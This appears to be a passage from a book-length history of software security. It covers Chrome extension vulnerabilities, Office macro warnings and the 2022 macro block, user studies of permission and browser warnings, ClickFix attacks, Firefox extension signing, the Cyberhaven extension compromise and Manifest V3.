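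Carlini and colleagues therefore wanted Chrome to ban unsafe coding outright. They worked out what each possible ban would do to the 100 extensions:

| Ban | Extensions it would fix | Extensions it would break | Of these, beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP scripts in the core | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Adding HTTP scripts to HTTPS websites | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Scripts written directly into an extension's HTML | 15 | 79 | 0 |
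| `eval` and similar functions | 3 | 32 | 2 |
| Fetching data over HTTP | 17 | 29 | 14 |

"An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture" (2012) recommended banning scripts loaded over HTTP and scripts written into HTML. The two bans would have prevented 47 of the 50 vulnerabilities in extensions' cores and 67 percent of all the vulnerabilities. They would have broken 80 extensions at first, but developers could have repaired all of them, mostly by moving code into separate files. Ten of the 13 domains that supplied HTTP scripts to extensions' cores already offered the same scripts over HTTPS.

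They advised against the other two bans. Forbidding `eval` would have fixed few extensions and permanently damaged two that used it to run scripts chosen by the user. A ban on fetching data over HTTP would have permanently damaged 14 extensions, because a developer cannot add encryption to somebody else's server. The ban on scripts in HTML would also have prevented most of the vulnerabilities that the HTTP ban would have stopped.

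Google acted partly because of this study. The Chromium Blog's *More secure extensions, by default* (2012) announced that Chrome 18 would apply a security policy to any extension that used version 2 of the manifest format. The policy blocked scripts written into an extension's HTML and scripts from outside its package. Against the researchers' advice, it also blocked `eval`. They calculated that the policy would remove every core vulnerability they had found. It could not stop extensions from adding HTTP scripts to HTTPS websites, so some of the website flaws that extensions introduced would remain.

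The change was gradual. Developers did not have to move to the new format immediately, and users could keep installing old extensions. *eval() re-allowed in manifest v2* (2012), a developers' discussion, reports that by September 2012 an extension could permit `eval` again by adding an exception to its manifest. But Chrome still rejected policies that allowed scripts from ordinary HTTP sites, so a developer could no longer expose users to an attacker on a café's network by typing `http` instead of `https` in a script's address.

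### The limit of the design

None of this was meant to stop a malicious extension. Carlini and colleagues excluded such extensions from their study because preventing them "requires completely different tactics", such as warnings, ratings and security scans of the store. Chrome's designers had made the same distinction. They pointed out in 2009 that a malicious extension might record passwords and send them to a server, but that some honest extensions did the same. They relied on users to choose reputable extensions from Google's gallery, and promised to remove any that proved malicious.

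In his bachelor's thesis, *Security Analysis of Browser Extension Concepts*, Knuth (2012) objected that honest but faulty extensions were only part of the threat. He compared four browsers and judged Chrome's design the most sophisticated, then built a Chrome extension that recorded everything the user typed on open web pages. The extension did not need to bypass any of Chrome's protections, because isolated worlds protect an extension from the page but not the page from the extension. Chrome displayed an extension's permissions before installation, but this could help only users who read them and could distinguish a legitimate password manager from an extension that steals passwords.

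## From asking users to blocking macros in Office, 2001 to 2026

Chrome's permission screen depended on the user's judgement, as Word's macro warning had, and Microsoft had already learned from Melissa how little that warning could achieve. Office 2000 stopped asking users about most macros in Word. Later versions of Office resumed asking, and Microsoft did not stop again until 2022.

### Why macro viruses faded and returned

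In 2001, Office XP extended Word's High security setting to Excel and PowerPoint. This setting disabled unsigned macros without asking the user. An Outlook update in 2000 had also made it harder for a macro to mail itself to an entire address book. Virus writers had easier options anyway, such as worms like Blaster (2003), which spread through flaws in Windows without anyone having to open a document.

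The High setting also blocked legitimate unsigned macros. Office 2007 changed the default to "Disable all macros with notification". Macros stayed off when a document opened, but a bar above the text let the user turn them on. In Office 2010 this took one click on a button marked "Enable Content".

Around 2014 criminals took up macros again. Most of the new macros did not copy themselves from document to document, as Concept and Melissa had. The criminals sent out the documents themselves, and the macro only had to download and start another program, such as ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. One click from each victim was enough. (The notification bar was seven years old by then, so it cannot explain the timing alone. Automatic updates had probably made attacks on software flaws more expensive, and a macro needed no flaw.)

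Attackers got users to enable macros by asking them to. Ducklin describes documents that "explained" which button to press, often with an arrow pointing at it and a believable reason for pressing it. According to *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, from the security company Proofpoint, attackers usually claimed that the content was important and that the reader could see it only by enabling macros. Microsoft's warning bar gave a general caution about macros, while the document gave clear instructions for viewing an invoice the reader wanted to see.

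The method became very common. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (2016) reported that 98 percent of the Office-targeted threats detected by its mail protection service for businesses used macros. That figure counts detections, so it doesn't measure how many people clicked.

### Protected View and the Mark of the Web

Office 2010 had also introduced Protected View, a sandbox in which a user could read a document from the internet while macros and other active content stayed off. This suited most people who received a letter or a price list, because they only wanted to read it. But anyone could leave Protected View by clicking "Enable Editing", after which the macro bar appeared, so attackers added that click to their instructions. Microsoft acknowledged that Protected View helped only as long as the user chose to stay in it.

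Office recognises a file from the internet by its Mark of the Web, a small label named Zone.Identifier that Windows attaches when a browser or mail program saves the file. The label holds the number of the security zone the file came from, one of the zones Internet Explorer used for websites. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, 3 stands for the internet and 4 for restricted sites, and by default only files from those two zones get the label. Windows stores the label in the file system rather than in the document, so it works on NTFS disks but not on those using the older FAT32 format, as many memory sticks do.

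The label records where a file came from, not who wrote it or what it contains, so a supplier's genuine order form and a criminal's fake invoice get the same label. The test is crude, but it doesn't require the user to use any judgement.

In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a policy that used the label to block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It covered downloads, attachments from outside the organisation and files on public file-sharing sites, but exempted files the user opened from the organisation's own cloud storage. Microsoft illustrated it with a fictional employee, James, who follows a malicious document's instructions and leaves Protected View. He then sees a notice that his administrator has blocked the macros, with no button to enable them. He becomes suspicious and alerts the IT department, but the policy would have kept the macros blocked even if he had still trusted the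 document.

The policy was off by default. According to Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again*, turning it on was easy in theory but not straightforward for small businesses and home users. Microsoft's documentation confirms part of the difficulty, because such policies work with the enterprise edition of Microsoft 365 Apps but not with the edition for smaller businesses. People without an IT department therefore kept the "Enable Content" button for another six years.

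### How Android users treated a permission screen

By then researchers had measured how people respond to questions of this kind. In one of the most detailed studies, *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people noticed and understood the permissions that Android apps requested. (Felt had also helped design Chrome's extension system.) At that time, an Android app listed its permissions in a manifest, much as a Chrome extension did. The user saw the list on the last page before installation and could accept all of it or cancel.

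The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online in September 2011, recruiting them through advertisements in apps. The next month they met 25 other users in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security until later, so that participants would not be more careful than usual.

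In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The observations gave almost the same result. Of 24 participants, excluding one who had never installed an app without help, four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew it existed but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said they had stopped looking. About 90 percent of apps displayed such a list, so seeing one was hardly a sign that something was wrong.

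Understanding was worse. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no incorrect one, and 53 percent of the answers included at least one correct choice. Many people had the general idea but misjudged how much a permission allowed. Some of the confusion came from the wording. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who correctly said it could make calls.

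A fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this group might protect others by writing reviews, because 22 of the 25 participants read reviews before installing the coupon app.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that browser warnings can be effective. The study recorded how users responded to 25,405,944 warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013, using data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it.

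Each warning filled the page and discouraged the user from continuing, but let them do so. A malware warning meant that the site might infect the computer, and a phishing warning that it might trick the visitor into giving away a password. An SSL warning meant that the browser could not confirm the identity of an encrypted site. The table gives the share of warnings that users bypassed:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
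|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most of the people who saw them. SSL warnings probably did worse partly because they were so often wrong. Google's list of malware and phishing sites contained very few mistakes, whereas an SSL warning could appear because an honest site's owner had misconfigured the server. People who have bypassed many such warnings without harm have little reason to obey the next one.

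The large gap in bypass rates between the two browsers' SSL warnings is harder to explain. Firefox's warning showed a policeman, used the word "untrusted" and took three clicks to bypass, while Chrome's took one. The number of clicks probably mattered little, since 84 percent of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks went on to the third. Chrome users also bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once whether to proceed and then make however many clicks are required.

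Factors other than the warnings' design explain some of the gap. Chrome did not let users bypass SSL warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, where they would probably have been careful. Leaving those cases out of the count could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions, while Chrome asked again at each visit. A person who visited one badly configured site nine times would add nine bypasses to Chrome's total but only one to Firefox's. Design still had a substantial effect. When Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 percent.

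There were also signs of fatigue. Chrome users bypassed the most common SSL error 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for an expired certificate, and they bypassed the common error faster. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of SSL warnings. The figures come from volunteers, who may be less cautious than other people, and Firefox's SSL figure comes from users of a test version, but neither problem could explain the difference between 7 and 70 percent.

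Together, the studies suggest that people tend to accept a prompt that appears often, is usually a false alarm and does not explain what is at stake, but that a warning can stop most people if it appears rarely, names a particular danger and is nearly always right. The tendency to accept frequent prompts is also a problem for AI agents that ask for approval at every step.

Office showed the "Enable Content" bar on both harmless and malicious documents, and in an accounts department that used macros every day, nearly all of them would have been harmless. The bar also could not describe what a macro would do, because Office had no information about that. Microsoft later connected Office to antivirus programs that could check a macro's behaviour as it ran, so security depended less on the user's answer.

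### Granting access by using a button

Another approach is to stop asking separate questions and to treat what the user does anyway as the answer. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, built a prototype of such a system. Suppose a person wants to take a picture in a chat app:

1. The app leaves a space on the screen for a camera button. The operating system supplies the button, and the app cannot draw on it or cover it.
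2. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so the app cannot slip it under the user's finger at the last moment.
3. The user presses the button. The system checks that the press came from a real input device and that the app did not simulate it.
4. The system lets the app take one picture.

The user never sees a permission dialog, and the app cannot use the camera at any other time. Earlier systems, including the two that Miller and colleagues described, already granted access to a file when the user picked it. Roesner and colleagues extended the idea to cameras, location, the clipboard and text messages. They also allowed some permissions to last for a session, which a navigation app needs.

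To find out whether this would work for real programs, they examined 100 popular Android apps. In 91 of them, every use of a sensitive resource could follow directly from a user action. Some of the other nine, such as weather apps that check the location at intervals, could use scheduled access or similar arrangements. Only five needed permanent access, for example to intercept outgoing calls. Android gave all 100 apps permanent access to every resource listed in their manifests.

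The design also fits what many people believe already happens. In a survey of 186 people, most thought that an app could not use the camera or send a text message before they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it should not be able to. In an earlier survey of 139 people, over 40 percent wrongly believed that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. Both samples were mostly men, so the exact percentages may not hold for everybody. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, a later study, similarly suggested that separate dialogs might be unnecessary for resources that apps use mostly in response to the user, and that background access should need its own authorisation.

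A button can still mislead users. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which the noughts are buttons that reveal the player's location. The system also cannot control what an app does with a file after the user hands it over.

This approach would have suited the macro at the veterinary practice, but it requires macros to start with no access, and a Word macro can do everything the user can from the start. Removing that authority would have broken legitimate macros that work through whole folders or run unattended. Microsoft kept the macros' authority the same and changed which macros could run.

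### The block of 2022

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio would block macros in files from the internet by default. In effect, the administrator policy of 2016 would now apply to everyone who used Office on Windows. The table compares what a user saw after opening such a file and, where necessary, leaving Protected View:

| | Earlier default | New default |
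|---|---|---|
| Banner | "Security Warning" | "Security Risk" |
| Button on the banner | "Enable Content" | "Learn More" |
| How to run the macros | Click the button | Open the file's Properties in Windows, tick "Unblock" and open the file again |
| If the user does nothing | Macros stay off | Macros stay off |

The last row is the same in both columns because the earlier default also kept macros off until somebody acted. The change was that Microsoft stopped offering to run them. Under the new default, a user has to leave the document to find the "Unblock" box, and has to already know about it or read about it on the page that "Learn More" opens.

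The extra steps may deter more people than Akhawe and Felt's findings about clicks suggest. Akhawe and Felt allowed that effort might begin to deter people above some threshold, and the warnings in their study always offered a way through on the screen. A malicious document can still explain how to find the "Unblock" box, but it can no longer point an arrow at a button Microsoft put just above the text.

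The new default reached users of a preview version on 12 April 2022. On 6 July, Angela Robertson, a Microsoft employee, wrote in an online comment that "a rollback has started" because of feedback, as The Hacker News (2022) reported. She apologised that Microsoft had begun the rollback before announcing it. Shane Huntley, who led a Google team that tracks government-backed hackers, called the rollback a "sad decision" on Twitter. He wrote that blocking macros would do far more against real threats than all the blog posts about them, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns* (2022).

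The complaints came from people whose work depended on macros. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), a post on a blog for database developers, supported the block but described Office users' response as "collective rage". One cause was that Windows did not always recognise a company's own files, so Office could treat a document as coming from the internet if an employee opened it from an office server by its numerical address. On 11 July Microsoft confirmed that the rollback was temporary and said it was working on usability.

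The block returned on 27 July. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* found that the new instructions for administrators were about a thousand words longer than the old ones. Most of the added words were in a table of ways to keep trusted documents working, such as those stored on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. Businesses on slower update schedules got the block between October 2022 and January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024. It does not apply to Office on Macs, on phones or in the browser.

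Office now goes through these checks when someone opens a marked file with macros:

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or administrator has designated as a Trusted Location, the macros run.
2. If a publisher on the computer's trusted list has signed the macros, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled the macros in this same file before the change, they run.
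5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

(Versions of Office sold for a single payment make the fourth check before the third.) A company can therefore keep its own macros working by signing them, much as Microsoft had intended in 2000. But trusting a publisher allows every macro signed with the same certificate, and anyone who can save a file in a Trusted Location can run macros on the computers that trust it. A macro that passes any of the checks runs with all the user's authority.

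### How attackers changed their attachments

Proofpoint found that the number of malicious email campaigns with macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, while the number using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent. A container file, such as a ZIP archive or a disk image, holds other files. A shortcut, the kind of small file behind a desktop icon, can start a program when opened.

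Containers could help attackers get around the macro block. The container got the Mark of the Web, but a document inside it might not, and Office would then treat the document as local. A container could also hold a malicious program, so the attacker did not need a macro. The use of shortcuts grew fastest, by 1,675 percent, which suggests that hardly any campaigns had used them before. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint follows started using them after February 2022.

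These figures count campaigns, not victims. One campaign may send a few hundred messages and another several million, and Proofpoint did not report how many recipients opened the files. A single large group can also distort the trend. The number of campaigns using an older type of Excel macro jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually busy that month.

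The period Proofpoint studied ended in June, but most people did not get the block until the end of July, so the block itself can have stopped very few of these attacks. Proofpoint thinks attackers were responding to Microsoft's announcements, first about the older Excel macros in October 2021 and then about the rest in February. That seems right, since more than half of the 15 groups that used disk images in this period started after January 2022. The figures therefore show how quickly attackers could change their methods, but not how well the block worked once it was in force.

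### ClickFix

Some attackers later stopped using files. In an attack known as ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test for whether the visitor is human. It tells the visitor to fix the problem by copying a command and running it on their own computer, which installs malware. Microsoft attributes the attack's success to people's habit of fixing minor technical problems themselves, and has helped customers deal with such campaigns since early 2024. VOI's *Microsoft Warns ClickFix Attacks Are Increasing Sharply* describes one campaign in which victims received confirmation of a trip they had not booked and followed a link to an imitation of Booking.com.

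Macro settings make no difference here because there is no macro. The command has the user's authority because the user ran it. In Hardy's terms, the user has become the confused deputy, someone who is allowed to run commands but doesn't know whose purpose this one serves.

Other safeguards for downloaded programs also lose much of their effect when the user enters a command by hand. macOS normally quarantines a downloaded application and checks its signature before it runs, but such a command can avoid parts of this process. In 2026 Microsoft described a ClickFix operation that used more than 250 web domains to target Mac users. The attackers' page displayed a forged "Verified Publisher" badge, which suggested to visitors that a signature had been checked when none had.

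In August 2025 Microsoft reported that ClickFix campaigns were targeting thousands of devices every day. According to VOI, Microsoft said in its annual security report that year that attackers first got in through ClickFix in 47 percent of the incidents where its Defender Experts team identified the method of entry. SC Media reported that this made ClickFix the most common method. The percentage covers only cases that one company's team saw, so it may not hold for attacks in general.

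By 2026, email attacks had largely moved away from malware. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) found that only 4 to 6 percent of the malicious payloads in emails between April and June delivered malware, while the rest were designed to steal passwords. Attackers still used Word documents, but often without any code. By June, Word documents carried 40 percent of the attacks that used QR codes. These percentages cannot be compared with the 47 percent for ClickFix, because they cover only what arrived by email, not how attackers got in.

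Attackers also called victims directly through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and meeting program. By the end of June, these fraudulent calls had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. The 2026 *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026) still listed ClickFix among the heavily exploited ways to break in by tricking people.

Blocking macros led attackers to give up a method that needed a click or two inside a familiar program, and ClickFix requires more steps from its victims. But neither Proofpoint's counts nor Microsoft's show whether fewer people got malware, and the attackers clearly found enough people who would follow the longer instructions.

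Microsoft advises organisations to teach employees that no genuine download or human-verification test requires them to paste a command. Apple has added a warning. From macOS 26.4, a user who tries to paste a suspicious command into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands, sees the message "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and an explanation that scammers often encourage people to do this. This is much more like the warnings people heeded in Akhawe and Felt's study than the macro bar was, because it describes the trick and most users will seldom see it. A command that the check misses still runs with the user's full authority.

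## Malicious extensions, store review and Manifest V3, 2012 to 2026

When Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet, it left users a way to unblock them. Google and Mozilla went further with browser extensions by deciding for users which ones the browser would accept. They had good reason, since permissions did little against an extension that somebody had written or bought to do harm.

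### Why a harmful extension looks normal

Ad blockers, translators, spelling checkers and password managers have to work on whatever page the user opens, so their developers request access to every website. A thief can write a translator that works well, with a manifest that looks exactly like an honest translator's, and use the same access to copy the user's bank statements while translating them.

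Somebody therefore has to examine what an extension does with its access. For Chrome this was mainly Google, which checks extensions submitted to its Chrome Web Store. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, a detection system that combined automated analysis with checks by human experts. Over three years it detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10 percent of all submissions, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of creation, before many people could have installed them.

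WebEval's detection rate was 96.5 percent, but fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection infected more than 50 million Chrome users, an average of over half a million each. The rate also excludes any malicious extensions that were never discovered.

A hypothetical example shows why a permission warning could not make up for those misses. Suppose developers submit 1,000 extensions, of which 100 are malicious, and that all 100 malicious extensions and 360 of the 900 honest ones request access to every website. If review catches 96 or 97 of the malicious ones, about 99 in 100 of the remaining extensions that request this access will be honest. A warning about the request would therefore nearly always be a false alarm, unlike the browser warnings that people heeded in Akhawe and Felt's study.

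Some harmful extensions also stayed in the store for a long time. Naked Security's *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip-off* reports that Google removed over 500 extensions, used by millions of people, only after outside researchers found them stealing browsing data and committing advertising fraud. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that "security-noteworthy" extensions remained available for years and affected almost 350 million users. That category includes extensions with exploitable flaws as well as malware, so the figure is not a count of victims. Harmful extensions were still getting past Google's checks when *It’s not Easy* (2025) examined whether machine learning could find them.

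### Borrowing another extension's powers

Mozilla's reviewers had a harder job than Google's because traditional Firefox extensions had full authority and could call one another's functions. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) showed how a malicious extension could use these calls to hide from a reviewer.

A reviewer checking whether an extension installs malware looks for code that downloads files or starts programs. A malicious extension can do without such code by calling a function in a popular download manager to fetch a file, then a function in a second extension to run it. Both of the other extensions are legitimate and need those functions for their own work, but the attacker uses them as confused deputies. To spot the attack, a reviewer would have to consider the new extension together with every other extension a user might have.

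The researchers built a tool, also called CrossFire, that looked for functions one extension could misuse in another. They found exploitable functions in nine of the ten most downloaded traditional extensions, all except Adblock Plus. In a random sample of 323 extensions from the top 2,000, the tool reported 351 weaknesses. A graduate student with less than a year's experience of writing extensions checked the results by hand, confirmed 255 of them, and needed about six minutes on average to produce a working attack.

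They also tested Mozilla's review with an extension called ValidateThisWebsite, which checked the current page for HTML errors. Its roughly 50 lines of code also called the security extension NoScript to open a web address the researchers had chosen, which for safety was an empty site of their own. They did not disguise the call. They requested Mozilla's most thorough review, in which people read the source code, and Mozilla accepted the extension two days later without a security warning. A single submission can't show how often reviewers would miss such a call.

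Mozilla's safer development kit separated extensions from one another, which worked much better. The researchers examined all 1,028 extensions on Mozilla's site that used the kit and found this kind of weakness in only five.

### Mozilla becomes the only signer

According to Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015), extensions that changed people's home pages or inserted advertisements into websites had become very common in Firefox. Almost all of them came from outside Mozilla's add-on site and never went through its review. Many were bundled with other software. Mozilla could disable an extension remotely once it had identified it, but the makers kept finding ways to make their extensions harder to find and block.

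Mozilla therefore decided that Firefox would accept only extensions that Mozilla had signed. Developers could still distribute them from their own websites, but first had to send each one to Mozilla for an automated check. If the extension failed, the developer could ask for a person to review it.

Some developers asked why they could not sign extensions with their own certificates, as publishers of ActiveX controls had. Mozilla's *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) explained that Mozilla could not then scan the code and would have to rely on contracts and the threat of legal action. This was roughly the accountability Microsoft had offered in 1996. Mozilla also thought such a system would favour established companies in places where Mozilla had offices.

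Others wanted a setting to turn off the requirement. Mozilla refused because another program could change the setting and claim that the user had agreed to the change somewhere in its licence terms. Melissa had switched off Word's macro warning in much the same way. If the rule was built into Firefox, an advertiser would have to alter the browser's program file to get around it, and Mozilla hoped antivirus companies would treat that as malware.

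Mozilla introduced the rule gradually. Firefox 43 required signatures by default but had a hidden setting to turn this off, according to Mozilla (2016). The setting no longer worked in the standard version of Firefox 48, released later that year. Many people who commented on Mozilla's *Extension Signing* were furious. Some had written extensions for their own use or depended on old ones that nobody maintained, and they now had to send these to Mozilla or use a special version of the browser. One commenter, an add-on reviewer with over 18,000 reviews, argued that the choice belonged to the user even if the user chose badly. Several others went back to Firefox 47, which left them with an outdated browser.

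Signing controlled which extensions Firefox would accept, but an accepted extension still had full authority. In August 2015 Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* announced a new interface called WebExtensions, largely compatible with Chrome's and with a similar permission system. Security was one reason for the change, and another was that traditional extensions depended so closely on Firefox's internal code that even reformatting that code could break them. Mozilla also expected permissions to make harmful extensions easier to recognise, and hoped to cut the wait for a review, which could last weeks or months, to five days.

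Traditional extensions stopped working in Firefox 57, in November 2017, as Mozilla had warned in *Firefox add-on technology is modernizing*. The change removed much of the authority that CrossFire had shown extensions could borrow from one another. It also permanently ended some popular extensions, because the new interface didn't support what they did.

### The certificate that expired in 2019

Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the chain of certificates that Firefox needed to verify an extension. Mozilla kept the key for a root certificate offline in a secure device. It used that key to sign an intermediate certificate, which it then used to sign a separate certificate for each extension. Nearly all extensions depended on the same intermediate certificate. When it expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, Firefox began to reject those extensions.

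*Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) describes an outage in which almost all extensions stopped working for millions of users. The rule that protected users from harmful add-ons had disabled extensions that had nothing wrong with them, including ad blockers and password managers. Firefox checked extensions about once every 24 hours, so some people lost theirs immediately and others much later.

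Mozilla had more than 15,000 extensions to repair, and signing them all again would have taken too long. Instead, it issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and key as the old one, so the existing signatures would work again once Firefox had it. An engineer first had to drive to where Mozilla kept the root key. Mozilla then sent out the certificate inside an add-on, using a system built for research studies, and signed the add-on with the new certificate so that Firefox would accept it.

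The fix began reaching users in less than nine hours, and most had it 6 to 12 hours after that. People who had opted out of the research studies had to wait for a new version of Firefox, and some users lost data from their add-ons.

Saint-Andre and Miller found that Mozilla staff knew the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. However, the teams running the signing servers believed that Firefox did not check the dates. The teams working on Firefox knew that it ignored the dates on individual extensions' certificates, but might not have realised that it still checked the intermediate one. Saint-Andre and Miller also found that people at Mozilla disagreed on the fundamental reason for signing extensions.

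The root certificate expired on 14 March 2025. Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) told users of Firefox versions older than 128, or 115 in the extended-support edition, that they had to update or lose their add-ons. One commenter's organisation still ran several applications on Firefox 51 and could not update immediately.

I think central signing was still worth having in 2015, when tens of millions of people had add-ons they never knowingly accepted. Eric Rescorla, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote after the outage that Mozilla had "serious problems with malicious add-ons" before it required signatures. But he gave no figures for how much signing had helped, while the harm from the outage was obvious to everyone who used an extension that weekend.

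### Sales and silent updates

Browsers normally install new versions of an extension automatically, which gets security fixes to users quickly. It also means that anyone who controls the developer's account can try to replace the program on every user's computer, with only the store's review of the new version to stop them. The new version keeps the permissions that users gave the old one, and Chrome prompts them again only if the new version needs broader access.

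One way to get control of an extension is to buy it. Developers of free extensions may earn nothing from them, and a buyer gets the extension's users, good reviews and permissions together. A dishonest buyer of the hypothetical recipe extension would get access to people's bookmarks and two cooking sites, while buying an ad blocker would give them access to nearly everything its users did online. Users of either extension might never learn that it had a new owner.

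Readers discussed this danger on the technology site Slashdot, under the headline *Chrome Extension Caught Hijacking Users' Browsers*. One suggested turning off automatic updates, but users would then have to install security fixes by hand. Another thought Firefox was safer because Mozilla reviewed each new version, so a malware author would probably not think it worthwhile to buy off a developer. The approval of ValidateThisWebsite suggests this was too optimistic.

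### The Cyberhaven attack

An attacker can also take over the developer's account. This happened in December 2024 to Cyberhaven, a Californian security company whose extension helps employers stop staff from copying confidential data into insecure services. Cyberhaven (2024) describes the attack:

1. On 24 December the attacker sent a phishing email to the extension's support address, which was public.
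2. An employee clicked the link and reached a genuine Google page. It asked him to let an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" use his account, and he agreed. His account had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Google did not ask for it here.
3. The attacker now had permission to publish in the Chrome Web Store, without ever having learned the employee's password. He or she copied the real extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4.
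4. Google reviewed the new version and approved it.
5. Chrome installed it automatically for some of Cyberhaven's customers.
6. When a customer who was logged in to Facebook visited the site, the extension collected their access token, cookies and details of any advertising accounts, and sent them to the attacker. It also looked for QR codes whenever the customer clicked on a Facebook page, probably to get past the site's extra login checks.

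Ting (2024), Cyberhaven's chief executive, wrote in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that the code was active for about 25 hours, until 2:50 a.m. UTC on 26 December. Cyberhaven had found it at 11:54 p.m. the previous day and removed the package within an hour, so the code evidently kept running in some browsers after the removal.

The campaign also affected other companies' extensions. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) gave an early estimate of the number of users in its headline. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reported that the campaign had potentially compromised over 30 other extensions, with more than 2.6 million users in total. The number of victims was probably lower, since at Cyberhaven only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received the malicious version. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven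 Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) concluded that the campaign had lasted months.

The attackers may also have wanted people's conversations with AI chatbots. Ting said early findings showed that the attackers were targeting logins to AI platforms as well as to advertising accounts on social media. But on the computers it analysed, Cyberhaven found instructions to steal data only from Facebook. The code also sent a fixed message to a ChatGPT address, for no apparent reason. A stolen chatbot login could expose all the conversations saved in the account. An extension with access to every website wouldn't need the login, because it could copy a conversation from the page as the user read it.

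Multi-factor authentication did not help because the attacker never had to log in. The employee had delegated his authority through a genuine consent page, and he presumably knew more about such requests than most people do.

Cyberhaven complained that the Chrome Web Store did not let it sign its own extension. Microsoft had chosen publishers' signatures for ActiveX, and they would have worked well in this case. Ting reported that the attacker had not obtained Cyberhaven's signing keys, so Chrome would have rejected version 24.10.4 if it had required the company's signature on every update. A signature from the store would not have helped, because the store had approved the malicious version. Mozilla had good reasons not to accept developers' signatures in place of review, but those reasons are not objections to requiring both.

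The company took away its developers' permanent access to the store and put its security team in charge of publishing. It also planned to host the extension itself and have its desktop software check that nobody had altered it.

### What Manifest V3 changed

By then, Google had spent several years on its own redesign of extensions. It announced Manifest V3, a new version of Chrome's manifest format, in 2019. According to *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024), the redesign was meant to improve security, privacy and performance.

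Manifest V3 banned remotely hosted code. Version 2 had let developers allow scripts from secure websites, so an extension could pass Google's review and download its harmful code afterwards. Developers must now put all the code in the package, where reviewers can examine it.

The ban on remotely hosted code would not have stopped the Cyberhaven attack. The package Google approved already contained the malicious code, which then downloaded a configuration file from the attacker's server naming the website to target. The ban did not cover that file because it was data, and the attacker could presumably have chosen another target without submitting a new version.

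The more controversial change affected how extensions block parts of a web page. Under the old interface, `webRequest`, Chrome held each request for a picture or script while the ad blocker's code decided whether to cancel it. The new interface, `declarativeNetRequest`, lets the extension give Chrome rules in advance, and Chrome blocks the requests that match them. An ad blocker that works this way does not need to see which addresses the user visits, so it can follow least privilege much more closely.

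Makers of ad blockers objected that Chrome limited the number and complexity of filtering rules. When a new advertising technique appears, a developer can write new code to block it, but can't use a type of rule that Chrome doesn't support. Critics also distrusted Google's motives, because the company earns most of its revenue from advertising. Google had planned to complete the change in early 2023 but postponed it to address developers' concerns, and that year it announced improvements to the filtering system.

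Some developers adapted their ad blockers to Manifest V3. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study of how the change affected ad blockers, cites a version that AdGuard built in 2022 and an experimental one called uBlock Origin Minus. Firefox kept the old interface, so the full uBlock Origin still works there, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Brave, a browser based on Chrome's open-source code, applies the same community filter lists itself, so its users can block advertisements without giving an extension access to their browsing. Mistaken rules in those lists could go uncorrected for weeks or months.

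Google's security case for Manifest V3 applied less well to extensions designed to steal data, because stealing data doesn't require blocking web requests. Chrome still let extensions watch requests, and content scripts could still read any pages the user had allowed.

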